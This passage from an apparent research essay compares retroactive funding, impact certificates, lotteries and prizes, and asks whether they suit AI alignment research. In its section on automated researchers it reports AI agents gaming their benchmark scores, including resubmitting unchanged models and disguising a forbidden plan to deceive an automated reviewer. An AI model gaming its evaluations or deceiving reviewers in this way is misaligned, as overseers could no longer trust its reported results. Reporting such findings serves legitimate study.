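In January 2026, Optimism suspended the programme for at least 12 months. Its *Season 9* (2026) explains that Optimism wanted to concentrate on its core software and business customers, and had found it inefficient to coordinate many separate teams. Optimism was considering other uses for the roughly 775 million OP still reserved for retroactive awards, many times what it had paid out. *Guide to Season 9* (2026) confirms that there would be no rounds in the next two seasons and adds that letting the community allocate money no longer suited the business strategy.

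The suspension is weak evidence against retroactive funding itself, since Optimism ended its other community-run grant experiments at the same time. But it illustrates the risk of investing on a promise of later payment. In late 2024, *Optimism Retro Funding* (Cervone, 2024) still listed another 800 million OP as planned for future rounds. Anyone who had backed a project in the hope of a share would have lost that hope about 14 months later, however good the work was.

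### Did the promise cause any work?

None of these trials measured whether the expectation of a reward led anyone to do useful work. Some of the awards can't have had that effect, because round 3 set no limit on how old the work could be, and voters could reward work finished before Optimism promised anything.

Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* is the most careful attempt to find an effect. He counted active developers on 315 projects that took part in round 3 and on 852 open-source projects that had never received retroactive funding. Over the year to May 2024, activity grew by 13.9% in the round 3 projects and fell by 0.4% in the others. Projects that received more OP per developer tended to grow more, but the correlation was weak.

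Cervone warns that this doesn't show causation, and the timing is another reason for caution. Voting took place in November and December 2023, so about half of the growth period came before any project could have received an award. Voters may have chosen projects that were already growing. Even a clean before-and-after comparison would mainly measure what developers do once they have the money, whereas the promise of retroactive funding is meant to influence their earlier decision about whether to start a project.

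Developers gave mixed accounts of whether the awards changed their work. In interviews during Season 7, people who maintained software tools alone and part-time said the awards led them to put that work ahead of other projects. One said, "Without the OP, I wouldn't have touched my tool this year". Teams at large, established projects generally said the money did not change their plans. Everyone in the first group had a reason to praise the programme, but the difference between the groups is plausible, since the same award matters more to one person than to a company with other income.

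The evidence is firmer that applicants respond to a funder's rules. Round 4 required applicants to publish their code, and more than 50 projects made theirs public to apply. Many had already been running for months or years, so the reward changed how they released their software but did not cause them to write it.

The charitable rounds are no more informative on this point. The founder of the Base Rate Times built it without investors. Some of the 18 funded projects might not have existed without the market, but nobody asked what their founders would otherwise have done, or followed a comparable group without access to investors.

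Nobody has tested the premise that past work is easier to judge, either. A test would require the same judges to value a set of projects before the work began and again after it ended, to show whether their valuations moved closer together. Optimism's voters judged only finished work, and the judges in 2023 valued the projects only at the end.

Optimism's evaluators have suggested paying a random half of the borderline projects and following both halves. That would measure the effect of receiving an award, much as New Zealand's lottery did for grants. To measure the effect of promising one, a funder would have to randomise its announcements. It could list twenty neglected problems, publicly promise to pay for good solutions to ten chosen at random, and measure how much work began on each of the twenty over the next two years. Researchers might move from the other ten problems to the ones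 with prizes, so the funder would also need to ask those who started work what they had given up to do it.

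## Does retroactive funding bring in independent judgment?

A promise of later payment could prompt plenty of new work without widening a field's range of ideas. Much depends on whether the investors who choose the projects can afford to disagree with the retroactive funder who eventually pays them.

### One dissenter is enough

In an impact market, one investor can start an unusual project by covering its cost, however many grant panels have turned it down. A golden ticket has a similar effect, but a funder chooses who holds one, whereas anyone who can legally invest may buy a certificate. Denis Drescher and his colleagues, replying to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, expected investors to far outnumber grant evaluators and to include people from other cultures and networks, who know of projects that funders would never hear about.

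Judging finished work can also show a funder its earlier mistakes. A commenter on *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* pointed out that if an investor profits from a project that ACX Grants passed over, the programme's own later valuation is evidence that the investor chose better. Ordinary grant rounds rarely produce such evidence, because many rejected projects never happen.

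The Hypercerts Foundation also argues that a retroactive funder that has not yet paid has a reason to want an accurate report on the work, whereas after an ordinary grant the funder and the grantee both want a favourable one.

### What investors are paid to predict

An investor who is right about a project earns nothing unless the retroactive funder agrees. Suppose two projects cost the same and would receive the same payment if the funder recognised their success. The conventional project has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the funder would have an 80% chance of recognising that success. The unconventional project has a 30% chance of succeeding, but the funder would have only a 20% chance of recognising it. The chances of payment are therefore 8% and 6%, so a profit-seeking investor should choose the conventional project, although it is only a third as likely to succeed. The funder's assumptions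 thus determine which project goes ahead, even though the funder never read a proposal.

People reasoned this way in Manifund's 2024 round. The retroactive funders planned to judge finished projects by the criteria they used for ordinary grants. When Manifund's staff recommended projects to investors, they also guessed who would buy them. One staff member liked a proposal to rethink the methods of psychology but did not expect the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for it. Another could easily imagine two of the funds paying for a video series on AI risk, antimicrobial resistance and farmed animals, and invested a token $50.

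Drescher and his colleagues doubted that investors would back projects no major funder clearly wanted, and they meant this to reassure readers about harmful projects. By the same reasoning, investors would also be unlikely to back good projects that the major funders undervalue.

Another argument in the comments on the 2024 round was that investors are unlikely to predict a funder's later views better than the funder can. This seems too strong, because although a funder knows its own tastes, an investor may know more about the team or the method. Investors can therefore add most when they agree with the funder on what would count as success but disagree about which projects will achieve it.

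### A working example

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has built a similar incentive into its grants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 "speculators" had a combined budget of roughly $20 million in February 2025, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. Each speculator can approve a grant alone, and that grant also guarantees the applicant's eligibility for the fund's next main round.

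Tallinn's recommenders in the main round later value each of these grants, and the fund adjusts the speculator's budget accordingly. In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which the recommenders later value at $33,000. Tallinn has set aside enough money to triple all such valuations, so $99,000 returns to Alice's budget, bringing it to $249,000. She never receives the money herself. The fund says that to increase her budget, "her best strategy" is to make grants that the next round will value highly.

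Alice is free to ignore this advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that the grants may not match the fund's long-term vision, because individuals choose them. But dissent becomes harder to sustain. Suppose two speculators start with $400,000 each and spend half their budget in every round. One gets back $1.50 for each dollar granted, and the other, whose tastes differ from the recommenders', gets back 50 cents. After four rounds, the first has about $977,000 and the second about $127,000.

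This moves money towards better judges if the recommenders are right, but towards people who make the same mistake if the recommenders share one. When a speculator is also a recommender, the fund ignores that person's own valuations in scoring their grants. This prevents self-dealing, but the valuations of like-minded colleagues still count.

### How many funders judge independently?

The pricing formula from the earlier certificate example can include the chance of recognition. Let s be the probability that at least one retroactive funder recognises a success and pays the full price. With cost C, required return r and chance of success p, the investor needs a payment of at least

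R = C(1+r)/(ps).

In that example, a $50,000 project with a 30% chance of success needed a payment of $200,000 from a funder certain to recognise its success. The required payment rises to $250,000 if the chance of recognition, s, is 0.8, and to $1 million if s is 0.2.

Suppose five funders each have a 0.2 chance of recognising the success, and any funder who recognises it would pay in full. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the price falls to about $297,000. If all five always make the same judgment, the chance remains 20% and the price stays at $1 million. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the funders all make the same judgment half the time and judge independently the other half.

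| Number of funders | Independent judgments | Half correlated | Identical judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $556,000 | $714,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | $297,000 | $459,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | $224,000 | $366,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the earlier example, a funder that recognises the success values it at $500,000. At that value, no investor will back the project if there is only one funder. Five funders are enough to get it started, whether they are independent or half-correlated. If they are half-correlated, though, adding more funders can never bring the price below $333,000.

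These gains require separate budgets. If each of the five funders agreed to pay a fifth of the price, and only if that funder recognised the success, the investor would again need $1 million, whether or not their judgments were independent. Paying the median of five valuations is worse, because at least three funders would have to recognise the success. The probability of that is only 5.8% when they judge independently, so the price would be about $3.5 million. The 2023 forecasting round used a median, so one enthusiastic judge could do little for the Indian journalism project.

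Adding voters to a single electorate doesn't create independent funders either. P2P Foundation's *Optimism* reproduces Vitalik Buterin's account of a debate over whether the network's voters should be a few experts or a much wider group, perhaps with some chosen by lot. More voters may reduce noise, but they still produce one award for each project. A large funder that wanted independent judgments could instead divide its retroactive budget among several people and let each decide alone which certificates to buy.

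Separate budgets also make it easier to sell a failure. If each funder mistakes one failure in twenty for a success and has a 0.2 chance of recognising a success, a single funder would make 37% of its payments to failed projects, and five independent funders would make 44%. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's objection also applies here, because the most generous buyer may have noticed something important or made a mistake.

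In *Impact Markets*, Alexander hoped for many funders with open-ended commitments, so that no investor would depend on a single funder. But he described effective altruism as "tightly-knit" and thought its funders' similar values would make their prices feel collusive even without an agreement. The funders in the 2024 round also differed greatly in size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given away as much as $33 million in a year, while none of the others usually gave more than about $5 million.

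### How clear are the results?

Results can overturn a shared prejudice if they are hard to explain away. Suppose one funder gave an approach a 30% chance of being sound before the work began and another gave it 1%. Both then see a result three times as likely if the approach is sound as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first funder's estimate should rise to 56% and the second's to only 3%. Ambiguous results like this one leave most of the earlier disagreement in place. If the result were a thousand times as likely, both estimates would exceed 90%.

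P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin, who concedes that past usefulness is "still often a source of disagreement" but expects ordinary voting to settle it reasonably well. However, voting can't remove a doubt that all the voters share.

Waiting may make the results clearer. In the running example, a funder with a 0.2 chance of recognising the success after one year would have to offer $1 million. If another three years of evidence raised that chance to 0.8, the price would fall to $432,000, even with a 20% return for each year of waiting.

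Retroactive funding is better suited to correcting shared errors about whether an approach will work than shared errors about whether success would be valuable. A funder may accept that a project conclusively answered its question and still think the question trivial, and investors who expect that reaction will not pay for the work.

### Should funders announce their criteria?

Drescher and his colleagues observed that people have a reason to start a risky project if they believe a prize committee would reward it, even if they are mistaken. Likewise, investors will avoid unusual work if they wrongly believe that a funder dislikes it. An open-minded funder therefore gains little unless it can convince investors in advance that it will consider such work fairly.

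Alexander discusses several ways to make payments more predictable. A funder could publish what it would have paid for a long list of past projects, or employ someone to tell prospective investors what different results would earn. Both would also encourage investors to choose whatever the funder already likes. Even loosely worded prices could discourage unusual work that standard measures don't capture.

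Criteria leave more room for independent judgment if they specify a result and allow any method of reaching it. Even then, it can be hard to keep judges' views about methods out of the decision. The British Longitude Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a "practicable and useful" way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. John Harrison's sea watch met the standard of accuracy on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The prize commissioners granted only half the reward at first, partly because they doubted that other clockmakers could copy the watch. One commissioner, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the Moon. Parliament voted Harrison a further £8,750 in 1773. It is still disputed whether the commissioners were prejudiced or reasonably cautious, and the Act's wording allowed for either.

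### Vaccines and carbon removal

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product on stated terms if someone develops and supplies it. The best-known example is the one for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* (NBER) reports that five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) explains that the donors paid a premium for early doses, and in return the manufacturers agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices.

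*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers developed three vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on the estimates. We also can't tell from the number of lives saved what manufacturers would have done without the commitment.

The commitment's six donors chose which disease to fight and what kind of product to buy, leaving manufacturers to decide how to make a vaccine and whether they could do so profitably. A company with a better idea for preventing another disease could not have earned anything from the fund. The donors also pooled their money behind one set of terms, so companies faced a single buyer.

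A binding promise solves one problem that certificates share. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model a donor who negotiates after the supplier has spent its money on development. The donor can then press for a low price, and a supplier who foresees this will invest too little. They also find that the best design for a commitment depends on how far the product has been developed. For research whose result nobody can yet describe, setting precise terms would require the funder to make the forecast that retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

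The carbon removal market shows the risk of relying on one buyer. Microsoft accounted for about 90% of the market in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to about 1.2 equal-sized buyers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that employees had told developers that purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons. At least three developers learned that Microsoft was shelving contracts under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

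The head of an industry group told Axios (*Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow*, 2026) that earlier deals would still shape the market for several years, because suppliers had yet to deliver much of what Microsoft had agreed to buy. Signed contracts thus gave suppliers some protection that hopes of future sales did not. This episode is more about a buyer's budget than its judgment, but investors in certificates would have to allow for both.

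### Investors from outside the circle

Alexander expected the first investors in impact certificates to be people like Google engineers interested in effective altruism. Some might have an undiscovered talent for choosing charities, but many would share the funders' assumptions. He hoped that venture capital firms would come later, with more money and expertise. These firms may be hard to attract. After three certificate programmes in 2024, Manifund had struggled to interest investors and had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

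Outsiders could bring knowledge that the funder's circle lacks, especially about whether a project will work. But they would still have to satisfy the same funder, and professional investors might study its preferences more carefully than anyone else. Alexander worries that investors with millions of dollars at stake would also lobby retroactive funders, much as defence contractors influence the US military. Lobbying could sometimes correct a shared error, because the owner of a successful but unfashionable project has a strong reason to gather evidence and get funders to look at it. But people who own failed projects have the same incentive to present them as successes.

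## Do these designs suit alignment research?

Most funding lotteries have awarded small grants in fields with hundreds of applicants. Alignment research has few donors and large grants, and some of its results could make AI systems more dangerous as well as safer. Researchers can measure success on some alignment problems within hours, but may argue for decades about the value of other work. No funder appears to have published a trial of a lottery for alignment proposals. Donors have tried retroactive payment more, offering prizes for finished alignment work since 2017.

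### Where would a lottery fit?

A partial lottery matters most when many fundable proposals compete for each award. Recent calls in AI safety attracted many applications, but the funders have not said how many of the rejected ones were fundable.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | more than 300 | 20 | up to £200,000 |
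| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research | no figure | no figure | mostly $50,000 to $5 million |
| AI Safety Fund, one group of grantees | no figure | 11 | about $450,000 on average |

The first two programmes belong to the UK government's AI Security Institute, and both have success rates of about 7%. The fourth belongs to an industry body, and its figures come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, from the AI Security Institute, concerns research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI, so only the Alignment Project shows how competitive alignment funding itself is.

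The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Alignment Project chose which projects to fund. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty of the 101 received grants.

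A draw at the end of this process would have given each shortlisted proposal a 59% chance of funding and done nothing for the 700 or so already rejected. If the assessors shared a mistaken idea of what is feasible or actionable, it would have affected mostly the first stage. A lottery would therefore have to come earlier. Suppose 240 of the 800 applications had passed a basic check of competence and safety. The institute could have drawn 101 of them by lot, helped those applicants as before and let the reviewers choose 60. Each of the 240 would have had a 42% chance of reaching the reviewers, and the staff would have had the same number of proposals to improve.

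The conventional process did produce some variety. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study the rules and incentives around AI systems, and LawZero, a nonprofit building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. These two projects would probably not fail for the same reason, although projects from different disciplines can still share an assumption.

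Coefficient Giving's 2025 call is less suited to a lottery. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months and offered to spend much more if the applications were good enough. Staff answered 300-word expressions of interest as they arrived, usually within two weeks. The call had no fixed number of awards, and staff never had all the proposals to compare at once. When a funder can pay for every project it considers good enough, a lottery only turns away projects it wanted to fund.

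When the budget is flexible, the important judgment is where to set the bar and for whom. The call listed 21 research areas and said they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It set a high bar for three of them: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Yet the call also said there was an "important and salient possibility" that no approach now under discussion would be sufficient for superintelligence. There may be good reasons for the high bar, since anyone can claim to have a radical new approach and few people can tell which claims are serious. But because the field depends so heavily on one donor, researchers with such a proposal have few other places to take it.

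A reserved pot would address this more directly than a general lottery. Coefficient Giving could set aside money for the three areas, remove incompetent and dangerous proposals, and draw lots if more remained than it could afford. It could also change the list. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements for trainees in the funder's technical team, says that drafting a section of a future call usually involves asking many outside people for their opinions. How much that widens the list depends on whom the trainees ask. Neither change would affect the grants that Coefficient Giving finds through its own research, which have no pool of applicants.

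### Large grants and mixed effects

Manifund counts 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 grants averaged about $390,000, and Manifund's own 234 averaged about $26,000. Manifund's grants are close in size to those the British Academy awards by lottery. A funder would find it much harder to defend choosing at random between two organisations that each need several million dollars to keep their staff.

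Large grants also make a lottery less reliable as a source of variety. If 30% of the proposals in a pool are unconventional and the funder draws five winners, the chance that none is unconventional is 17%. With 60 winners, as in the Alignment Project, that chance is negligible. A funder that makes only a few large awards would do better to reserve one for an unconventional proposal.

Manifund concluded from its own rounds that impact certificates for small grants aren't worth the work of coordinating founders, investors and judges. A typical Alignment Project grant, at about £450,000, might be large enough to justify that work, but someone would then have to risk that much on a single piece of research.

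Some alignment work might also speed up the development of more capable AI. For example, the Alignment Project funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust an AI model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The method Silverstein helped develop follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions. The project will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers could use it to build safer systems, more powerful ones, or both.

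A funder would normally screen out dangerous proposals before a lottery, but in alignment research the screen depends on assumptions that divide the field. A reviewer who expects steerable training to make AI safe will see work on it as worth some risk, while one who thinks no system trained this way can be safe will see the same work as faster progress towards a disaster. A panel that shared either view could pass or block a whole line of work on safety grounds, and the lottery would not affect that decision. One project can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a safety check in alignment is harder to separate from research taste than a rule against making viruses more contagious.

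Retroactive payment would not penalize anyone for the faster progress. A funder might pay for the steering method while AI companies rewarded its inventors for speeding up progress, and an investor would gain from both.

### When a test can settle the matter

Retroactive funding works best when payer and researcher can agree in advance on what counts as success, as they already can for some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, privacy violations and the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs.

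Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive scores on three to five public benchmarks. Each score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered:

(score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline).

The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark per problem from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

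A retroactive funder could copy this arrangement almost unchanged by paying a fixed sum for each tenth of the distance covered on a hidden test. Judges' preferences about methods would hardly matter, and the funder would pay researchers within days.

But work of this kind may soon need no investors. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing for training and tests. They also paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt each and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even so, a funder that can buy a search at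 that price has little reason to organise a market in certificates for the result.

Agents rewarded for their scores also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem. People competing for money would have similar temptations, so a funder would need to limit the number of entries and keep its final test secret.

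On a given problem, the agents mostly converged on one approach. Of their methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs, 98% had the same basic form, as did 95% of those for power-seeking. Their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Giving five agents five different starting ideas from human researchers did not help. When the researchers forced two agents to produce more novel methods, the winning method for one problem did much better than usual in a separate behavioural audit, while the winning method for the other did worse. Variety may matter little on problems where researchers can quickly tell from a score which approach works, but the case for it is stronger where they have no such score.

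### When nobody can check the answer

People want to know whether a powerful AI system will behave well once they rely on it, and the benchmarks are a proxy for this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm. They must infer it from weaker models, artificial tests and signals inside the model. Much of alignment research therefore consists of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and which people make systematic errors in judging.

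Their main subject is research by AI agents, but several of their arguments apply to grants. They count deciding which research directions deserve resources as one of these tasks. They also compare future evaluators of AI-generated research to a funding body assessing a grant's results, and expect those evaluators to miss errors. If they are right, a retroactive funder would find finished alignment research hard to judge for much the same reasons that proposals are.

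Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. A retroactive funder in 1880 would presumably have paid well for research on it. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually persuaded physicists to abandon the aether. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. With alignment, the decisive test may come only when someone deploys a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

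Paying for each finished project separately is also a problem because a project's value depends on whether it shares errors with other projects. Suppose two safety tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time, so the second test is very valuable. If they always miss the same models, both miss it 20% of the time and the second test adds nothing. A funder that judges the tests one at a time would pay the same for both, since each looks equally good by itself. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even when every piece of evidence is sound, if the people combining the evidence misjudge how far its errors overlap. A retroactive funder in alignment would have to value each result in light of all the others, and pay more for work that could expose a shared mistake.

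Delay makes the price worse. Take a £450,000 project with a 30% chance of success, an investor who wants 20% a year, and a 50% chance that a retroactive funder will recognise a success. If t is the number of years before payment, the price the funder must promise is

450,000 × 1.2ᵗ/(0.3 × 0.5).

That is £3.6 million after one year, £7.5 million after five and £18.6 million after ten. Waiting lowers the price only if the chance of recognition rises by more than 20% a year, so it would have to more than double between the first year and the fifth. It may do so for an experimental result that other laboratories can repeat, but for a theory about systems that do not yet exist, five more years may bring only more argument. The 2025 call from Open Philanthropy noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. If they are right, the verdict might also arrive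 too late to be useful.

A lottery copes better with this uncertainty because the funder only has to decide whether a theoretical proposal is competent and safe, not whether the theory is right. But a lottery doesn't help the funder tell good theory from bad, so the funder would have to accept many projects that lead nowhere.

### What did the alignment prizes pay for?

From 2017 to 2019, the AI Alignment Prize rewarded finished work on alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has since advised several AI safety funders, ran it with Vladimir Slepnev. Paul Christiano, who had proposed impact certificates three years earlier, funded it. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the number of entries and awards in each round.

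| Round | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2017 | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2, early 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3, mid-2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4, late 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize tripled the planned first-round total of $5,000 because the entries were better and more numerous than they had hoped (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). A year later, the average entrant could expect five times as much money as in the first round, but only a quarter as many people entered. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation kept falling (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019).

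The discussion under that announcement is the best account of why. One organiser thought that people "usually won't work for the mere chance of money" unless the sum is enormous. Several readers said that the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the work anyway, and one of these readers had stopped thinking about the prize for that reason. Another looked through the winners and found nobody with a full-time job outside alignment. A winner corrected this reader, saying that he had spent five to ten hours a week of his spare time developing his idea while studying and doing research in chemistry.

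Without investors, only people with another income can afford to pursue retroactive funding. In its call, Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to take between six months and two years and offered to pay salaries for that time. Few independent researchers could work for two years with only the chance of a prize as payment.

The prize did lead to some work. Vanessa Kosoy won the third round's first prize of $7,500 for an essay setting out a mathematical research agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the essay for explaining why she worked on the problems she did. In the later discussion, she wrote that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. The research behind it was already under way, so the prize seems to have produced a clearer explanation of existing ideas.

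Readers suggested committing to keep the prize going for years, because researchers won't spend six months on an idea if the prize may be gone by the time they finish. They also suggested deducting from the prize any salary or grant that the winner had already received for the work, so that the money went to people without other support. A market in certificates would need an exception to this rule, which would otherwise penalise projects for having found investors. The organiser who had suggested ending the prize came to favour smaller, steady payments to beginners, which are close to ordinary grants, over a contest.

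The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, ran a better-funded contest in early 2022 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI model's answers to match the information it holds, even when people can't check them. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 to more than a quarter of them, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

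The Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly avoided the difficulty of judging theory by looking for a counterexample to each proposal, a case in which it would fail, instead of trying to prove that it would work. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, once a counterexample had been published, later entries had to overcome it. Everyone could see the objection and try to answer it, which must have made the decisions less dependent on taste. ARC still chose the problem, decided which counterexamples counted and awarded prizes at its own discretion, so an entrant who thought the problem badly posed had no way to win. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

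The contest did not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. ARC later published a paper about an open mathematical question that it called central to its approach, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still used the problem as an example of research that is hard to supervise. A solution was a lot to expect from a two-month contest. ARC paid for short proposals soon after receiving them, so it learned how many people had ideas worth discussing but little about whether delayed payment can support years of research.

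In a third contest, held in 2023, Open Philanthropy targeted shared assumptions directly by paying for essays that might change its views on AI. It gave two first prizes of $50,000, one of them for an argument that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A second prize of $37,500 went to an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will, by default, hide bad intentions during training. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the "best recent challenge" to Open Philanthropy's outlook. The funder was at least right to seek criticism of its own assumptions, but it still judged which criticism was best, and nobody has shown whether the essays changed any grants.

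### Two panels and one draw

None of these contests can show whether a different way of choosing projects would produce better alignment research. A trial could begin with two panels chosen for their opposing assumptions. One might consist of researchers who expect future AI systems to resemble present ones, and the other of researchers who expect present methods to fail. Both would read the same proposals without seeing each other's verdicts. A separate group would remove dangerous proposals. It would include members of both camps, since they may disagree about danger too.

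Every proposal that either panel accepted would enter one draw. Suppose the funder receives 400 proposals and can fund 60, and each panel accepts 120. If both panels accept 80 of the same proposals, 160 enter the draw.

| Accepted by | In the draw | Funded, on average | Not funded, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both panels | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Panel A only | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Panel B only | 40 | 15 | 25 |

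A funder that required both panels to agree would never support the 30 projects in the last two rows. Because the lottery picks proposals at random within each row, the funded ones are a fair sample of their row. A funder using the lottery could see whether projects with only one panel's support turn out worse than those that both panels liked. If the panels had chosen independently, they would have agreed on only 36 proposals, so an overlap of 80 would show that they share a good deal of judgment despite their differences, but not whether that shared judgment is correct.

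The funder would also follow the 100 unfunded entrants. Some would abandon their projects, some would find money elsewhere and some would do the work without funding. If other donors funded most of the proposals that both panels liked but few of the rest, a grant would make the most difference to projects with one panel's support, even if those projects were slightly worse on average.

People from outside both camps would score the results without knowing who had accepted or paid for each project. They could use a hidden benchmark where one exists. For theoretical work they could give two scores, one for how useful the result would be if panel A's view of future AI is right and one for how useful it would be if panel B's is. Strong work based on an unpopular assumption would then receive one high score and one low score instead of a mediocre average. Mathematicians and economists could check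 the reasoning, but they would need some training in the field to judge its importance, and whoever trained them might pass on one camp's assumptions.

### How many projects would it need?

Suppose that 30% of the projects in one group succeed and the funder wants to detect a rise to 40% in another. By the usual conventions, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of projects needed in each group is

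n = [1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]²/(p₂ − p₁)².

With success rates of 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 356 projects in each group, or about 360. The next table shows how the number changes with the size of the difference, and how many rounds of 60 grants would fund enough projects for two equal groups.

| Success rates to tell apart | Projects in each group | Rounds of 60 grants |
|---|---|---|
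| 30% and 60% | 42 | 2 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | 4 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 12 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | 38 |

Twelve rounds at the Alignment Project's average grant would cost about £320 million. One round, with 30 projects in each group, could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached at least about 65%. The last row is the most discouraging. Much of the argument for unconventional research rests on rare, very large successes, and a doubling in their frequency would be almost impossible to detect in a trial of any realistic size.

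Comparing funded with unfunded entrants is cheaper because following an unfunded project costs very little. In the example, each round adds 60 funded and 100 unfunded entrants. Five rounds would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40%.

The trial would need still more projects if some of them shared assumptions. Suppose the projects that only panel B accepted come in sets of ten that depend on the same idea, with a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes within a set. By the reasoning that applied to correlated judges, ten such projects carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones. If the same were true of the projects in the other group, the trial would need about 680 projects in each group instead of 360. In the extreme case, where all of panel B's projects depend on one assumption, the funder observes a single success or failure however many it supports.

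A trial that scores projects on a scale needs fewer of them than one that records only success or failure. In a worked example for a British health programme, Stafford and colleagues calculated that a trial would need 132 funded studies in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, which they describe as moderate. With one application in five funded, the trial would require 1,320 applications. They estimated that a large funder would take 7.3 years to allocate the grants and would have final results in about the seventeenth year.

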